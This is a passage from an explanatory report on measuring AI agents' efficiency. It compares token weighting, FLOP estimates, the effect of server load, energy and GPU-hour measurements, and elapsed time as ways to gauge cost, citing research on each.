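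Weights like these make the measure depend on prices again. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, the weights for cached input, fresh input and output would be in the ratio 1:20:100 instead of 1:2:12. Suppose one agent uses 2 million cached tokens and 20,000 output tokens, and another uses 1 million and 80,000.

| Weights (cached, output) | First agent | Second agent | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 12 | 2.24 million | 1.96 million | Second |
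| 1 and 100 | 4 million | 9 million | First |

Fixed weights protect the comparison from later price changes, but the result still reflects one provider's prices on one date.

### Computation

A model multiplies and adds once per parameter for each token it processes, so a common estimate is

FLOP = 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so its active parameters can be a small part of the total.

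| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 30 billion | 300 billion |
| Tokens processed | 1 million | 0.2 million |
| Computation | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

The large model uses a fifth of the tokens but twice the computation.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) applies this rule to an agent model with 8.19 billion parameters. It counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes, and 6 for each token used in training. A million tokens of agent runs therefore take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

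The simple formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the history gets longer. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for it. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and an attention width of 4,096, this term adds about 2% to the computation for a 2,000-token prompt and about 80% for a 100,000-token prompt.

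More detailed formulas can introduce their own errors. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) uses a formula that also accounts for attention. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it gives nearly 6 operations per parameter for each evaluation token, even when the text is very short. The constants seem to describe a training step, which takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model without training it, so the paper's evaluation figures are probably almost three times too high.

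Cached input can cause a much larger error. In the forty-call bug-fixing run, 4.8 million of the 5.1 million input tokens are cache reads, which the model doesn't process again. Applying the formula to every token would give about 17 times as much computation as applying it only to new input and output.

The formula also ignores the movement of data between memory and processor, which often limits how fast a model can generate tokens. Two models that require the same number of floating-point operations can therefore need very different amounts of chip time.

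Kapoor and colleagues show how active parameters can mislead a buyer. In 2024, Mistral promoted its Mixtral 8x22B model with a chart that used active parameters as a stand-in for cost. The chart made the older Mixtral 8x7B seem to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the host Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. Kapoor and colleagues presume Mistral chose active parameters because they made its models look better, and warn that comparisons would lose their value if every developer did the same.

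The price difference may also have reflected a difference in serving cost. Mixtral 8x7B uses about 13 billion parameters per token, but a host has to keep all of its roughly 47 billion in memory. Aun and colleagues measured a related effect on gpt-oss-20b, another mixture-of-experts model. The GPU read 4.1 GB of weights per step when serving one request and 13.2 GB when serving 64 together, because different requests used different sub-networks. Mixtral's active parameter count may therefore have understated its serving cost as well as its price.

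Outsiders can't calculate FLOP for a model of unknown size. *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Semakin, Losev and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on a chemistry task, but parameter counts were known for only 16.

### How server load changes the work behind a token

To write one token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. If the server is writing replies to many requests at once, it can read the weights once and use them for all the requests. Each request also needs its own stored values for the text so far. Aun and colleagues write the memory traffic per output token as

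weights ÷ number of requests served together + stored values for this request

The weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 8 GB at 8-bit precision, and the stored values for a 2,048-token history take up about 0.27 GB. When the server handles one request at a time, it reads about 8.3 GB per output token. When it handles 70 requests together, they share each read of the weights, so the server reads 8 ÷ 70 + 0.27 ≈ 0.38 GB per output token, about 22 times less.

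The paper's more exact calculation gives a factor of 22.5, based on the model's architecture and the memory of one workstation GPU rather than on direct measurement of that range. Under other assumptions about memory, precision and history length, the factor lies between 10.1 and 47.9. It could differ for larger models on data-centre hardware, but they benefit from sharing for the same reason.

The token count and the FLOP estimate are the same at either load. Aun and colleagues prove that no charge for individual requests can have all three of these properties:

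- The charges for separate requests add up to the charge for the whole workload.
- The charge doesn't depend on who else is using the server.
- The total exactly matches the resources used.

The proof compares serving identical requests together to serving them one at a time. Under the first two properties, the total charge must be the same in both cases, but the resources used differ. An agent's hardware use therefore has no single value, however carefully an evaluator measures it, and any figure has to be reported with the load.

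The team also simulated five customer groups sharing servers that ran four models, based on measurements from three GPUs. They compared each group's share of the bill with its share of GPU time. A perfect method would charge every group the same amount per unit of GPU time, for a ratio of 1.

| Charging method | Highest charge per unit of GPU time ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Every token costs the same | 7.36 |
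| Published prices for each model | 5.05 |
| Estimated work, assuming 32 requests together | 2.39 |
| Estimated work, adjusted for the actual load | 1.06 |

Prices approximated GPU time better than plain token counts did, but both were far off. Estimating the computation from the model's design greatly reduced the error. Most of the remaining error came from server load, which only the company running the server can see.

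Cached input also takes more hardware time than its low price reflects, because the GPU rereads the stored history for every token it writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the team measured the cost of a cached input token at 58% of that of a fresh one when the reply was 420 tokens long, although providers commonly charge 5% to 10% of the fresh-token price. The paper's formula gives about 17% for a 50-token reply, so the gap is smaller for agents that mostly write short tool calls. Many newer models also store less data per token. Aun and colleagues conclude that low cache prices shift part of the cost of cached input onto the price of output.

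### Energy and hardware time

Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can measure its energy use directly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, running on a two-GPU server that handled one task at a time.

An average task used 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours. At the server's average power of 1,406 watts, that is about 35 minutes, or 1.2 GPU-hours with two GPUs. The agent occupied both GPUs for the whole run, even though their combined power fell from about 800 to 150 watts while it waited for tools. On a shared server, other requests could have used the GPUs during those waits.

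GPU-hours avoid both the markup and changes in rental prices, but they are directly comparable only on the same kind of chip at a similar load. Energy makes different chips easier to compare, but it still depends on the load. Luo and colleagues' agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when answering chat prompts at full capacity. Solving math problems without tools, also one at a time, took 32 times as much, so most of the 63-fold gap seems to come from serving a single request at a time rather than from anything specific to agents.

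An evaluator who measures an agent on an otherwise idle server will report far more energy than a busy provider would use. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* finds that prominent public estimates based on non-production conditions are 4 to 20 times too high. Measurements on a home computer are also likely to be too high, because running a model at home usually takes more energy per token than running it in a data centre (Adolf, 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*).

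The result also depends on which parts of the computer the researcher measures. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the GPUs accounted for only 55% to 59% of the server's energy use. *ProgRouter* (2026) measures only GPU energy and treats the CPU and memory as negligible. That may be acceptable for comparing agents that use tools in similar ways, but an agent that spends a long time running software tests would look more efficient than it is, because much of that work happens on the CPU.

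Even an accurate measurement of energy per token can lead to the wrong choice of model. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents running on 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two open-weight models. The 4-bit versions used 6% to 16% less energy per output token on average across 29 tasks. But on some tasks they used more energy per completed task, up to 3.5 times as much.

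The team separates the causes with this equation:

energy per completed task = energy per output token × output tokens per completed task × (total energy ÷ energy of model calls)

As with cost per solved task, the total includes the energy and tokens used in failed attempts. On one database query, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token but wrote 59% more tokens per completed task. The last factor was 6% lower for the 4-bit version, so that version used 0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 ≈ 1.29 times as much energy. Both versions completed all ten attempts, so the extra energy came entirely from longer runs. On other tasks, the 4-bit version sent badly formatted tool calls, repeated tests it had already passed, or gave wrong answers.

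Energy use also depends on the agent's design. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared single model calls with one, two and four cooperating agents on 15 combinations of software task and hardware. Single calls used the least energy in 11 of them and the four-agent design in none. The energy figures are averages per run, so they don't show which design used the least energy per correct result.

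Outsiders can't directly measure how much energy proprietary models use, and developers disclose little. According to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Google put its median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, and Sam Altman gave a figure of about 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query. Epoch AI estimates about 0.6 watt-hours for a reply from a free chatbot, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. All three figures are for chat messages, which are much shorter than agent runs.

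People who want to know how much energy an agent uses have to estimate it. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reports that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tracked 1,138 prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over eight weeks and estimated their electricity use. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) starts from published figures for a typical chat query, estimates the energy used per token for each type of token, and multiplies those estimates by the token counts in his own logs.

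Estimating energy from token counts is a reasonable way to find the rough scale of an agent's electricity use. But it adds little to a comparison of two agents on the same model, because the energy figure is just a weighted token count. If the estimated energy per output token is wrong, the ranking of the agents can be wrong too.

Other estimates start from the hardware. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, model the energy per token as

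rated power × assumed utilisation × data-centre overhead ÷ tokens per second

Across 19 services hosting gpt-oss-120b, output speed varied 12-fold and modelled energy per correct answer varied 6.2-fold. The energy estimates assume 70% utilisation when the provider doesn't disclose it.

The weak point is the speed, which Gao and colleagues measure as the rate at which one user receives tokens. Energy per token depends on the total output of all users on the same hardware. Serving many users at once saves energy but can slow the service for each of them, and the formula would then make the service look wasteful. Since sharing hardware can change the work per token by a factor of ten or more, a 6.2-fold difference in modelled energy doesn't reliably show which service uses less.

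### Elapsed time

Anyone can time an agent, even one that runs on a proprietary model, and buyers often care how long they wait. But time is a poor measure of how much work the agent does. An agent can run ten copies of itself in parallel, finish sooner and use ten times as many tokens.

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests agents on converting neuroscience data for reuse, reports both token use and time. With a minimal prompt, OpenAI's Codex typically used 13 million tokens and took 25 minutes, while Claude Code used 5.5 million and took 41 minutes. With a more detailed prompt, Codex again used about twice as many tokens as Claude Code (25 million against 12 million) but was slightly slower (62 minutes against 56).

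Longer runs are not reliably more accurate either. *AlphaDiana* (2026) timed 6,848 matched attempts for each of four systems on reasoning problems and found no consistent relation between time and accuracy. Its times include provider delays, scaffold overhead and time spent running tools.

Evaluators who run many tasks at once to save time can also slow the agent down. Suppose the forty-call bug-fixing run takes 10 minutes alone, and the provider limits the evaluator's account to 2 million input tokens per minute, including cached tokens. Twenty simultaneous runs need 102 million input tokens, so finishing them all takes at least 51 minutes. The agent then looks up to five times slower than it would be for a user with one bug to fix. A provider that gives the evaluator a higher limit would also make its models look faster.

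Rate limits can also lower accuracy on tasks with deadlines. *ARE* (2025), which presents a platform for testing agents in simulated environments, reports that proprietary models scored lower in real-time experiments, largely because rate limits delayed the agents. The paper omits the scores because other researchers could not have reproduced them. Its benchmark counts the time a model takes to generate output but excludes time lost to repeated server errors.

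Recorded time also depends on the software used to run the benchmark. *Rollout Cards* (2026) found two scripts for running OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, that record different times for the same task. One has a fixed pause of at least 30 seconds and counts the 5 to 15 seconds that the virtual machine takes to start. For an agent that needs two minutes, this would add roughly a third to the recorded time.

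Researchers have several ways to reduce these distortions:

- *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) runs most of its experiments in parallel but measures time separately, on 30 problems run one after another.
- *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate computers, separates the agent's own time from the time the computer takes to respond.
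- *Avalon-M1* (2026) calculates a time for teams of agents instead of using the clock. It uses set rates for the model's tokens and measured times for tools, then adds up the longest chain of steps that had to wait for each other.

A calculated time doesn't depend on server load, so it suits comparisons between agent designs. Buyers can't use it to predict how long they will wait, because their requests will have to queue. To measure that wait, an evaluator should time the real service at several hours of the day and report the slowest runs as well as the median.

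### Choosing between physical measures and dollars

Dollars are the right measure for a company buying an agent, as Kapoor and colleagues argue. The company gains nothing from an agent that uses less computation if the provider keeps the saving. A faster agent may still be worth more, but its speed should be reported alongside the price, not instead of it.

Someone who claims that one agent is technically more efficient than another should measure chip time or energy per solved task, on stated hardware and at a stated load. Outsiders can rarely test such a claim about two proprietary models, because they would need the developers to disclose their hardware use.

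Reporting both dollars and a physical measure is worthwhile because the two can differ in useful ways. Suppose the hosts of the small and large models from the FLOP example charge $0.40 and $1.50, respectively, per million tokens of any type.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 million | 0.2 million | Large |
| Computation | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | Small |
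| Price | $0.40 | $0.30 | Large |

The small model's host charges 2.7 times as much per operation. It may have a higher markup, or its servers may be underused. One of these is the likely explanation if the model is open-weight and several other hosts charge $0.15 per million tokens. In that case, a buyer can switch hosts and pay $0.15 instead of $0.40.

Other disagreements also tell the reader where to look next:

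| Disagreement | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses fewer tokens but costs more | A larger model, a higher markup, or more output relative to cached input | Token counts by type, then other hosts' prices |
| It uses less energy per token but more per solved task | Longer attempts or more failures | Tokens per attempt and success rate |
| It uses more tokens but finishes sooner | A faster service or more work in parallel | Tokens per second and the number of simultaneous calls |

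Claude Opus 4.1's price kept it off some of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's dollar frontiers. Its token counts can't show whether that price was due to the model's size or Anthropic's markup.

If one team measured energy on an idle server and another on a busy one, a tenfold gap between their agents may be entirely due to load. A gap in elapsed time may likewise be entirely due to different rate limits on the teams' accounts. Evaluators who can't match these conditions should leave the figures out of a ranking and publish token counts by type, which others can later combine with better information about the hardware.
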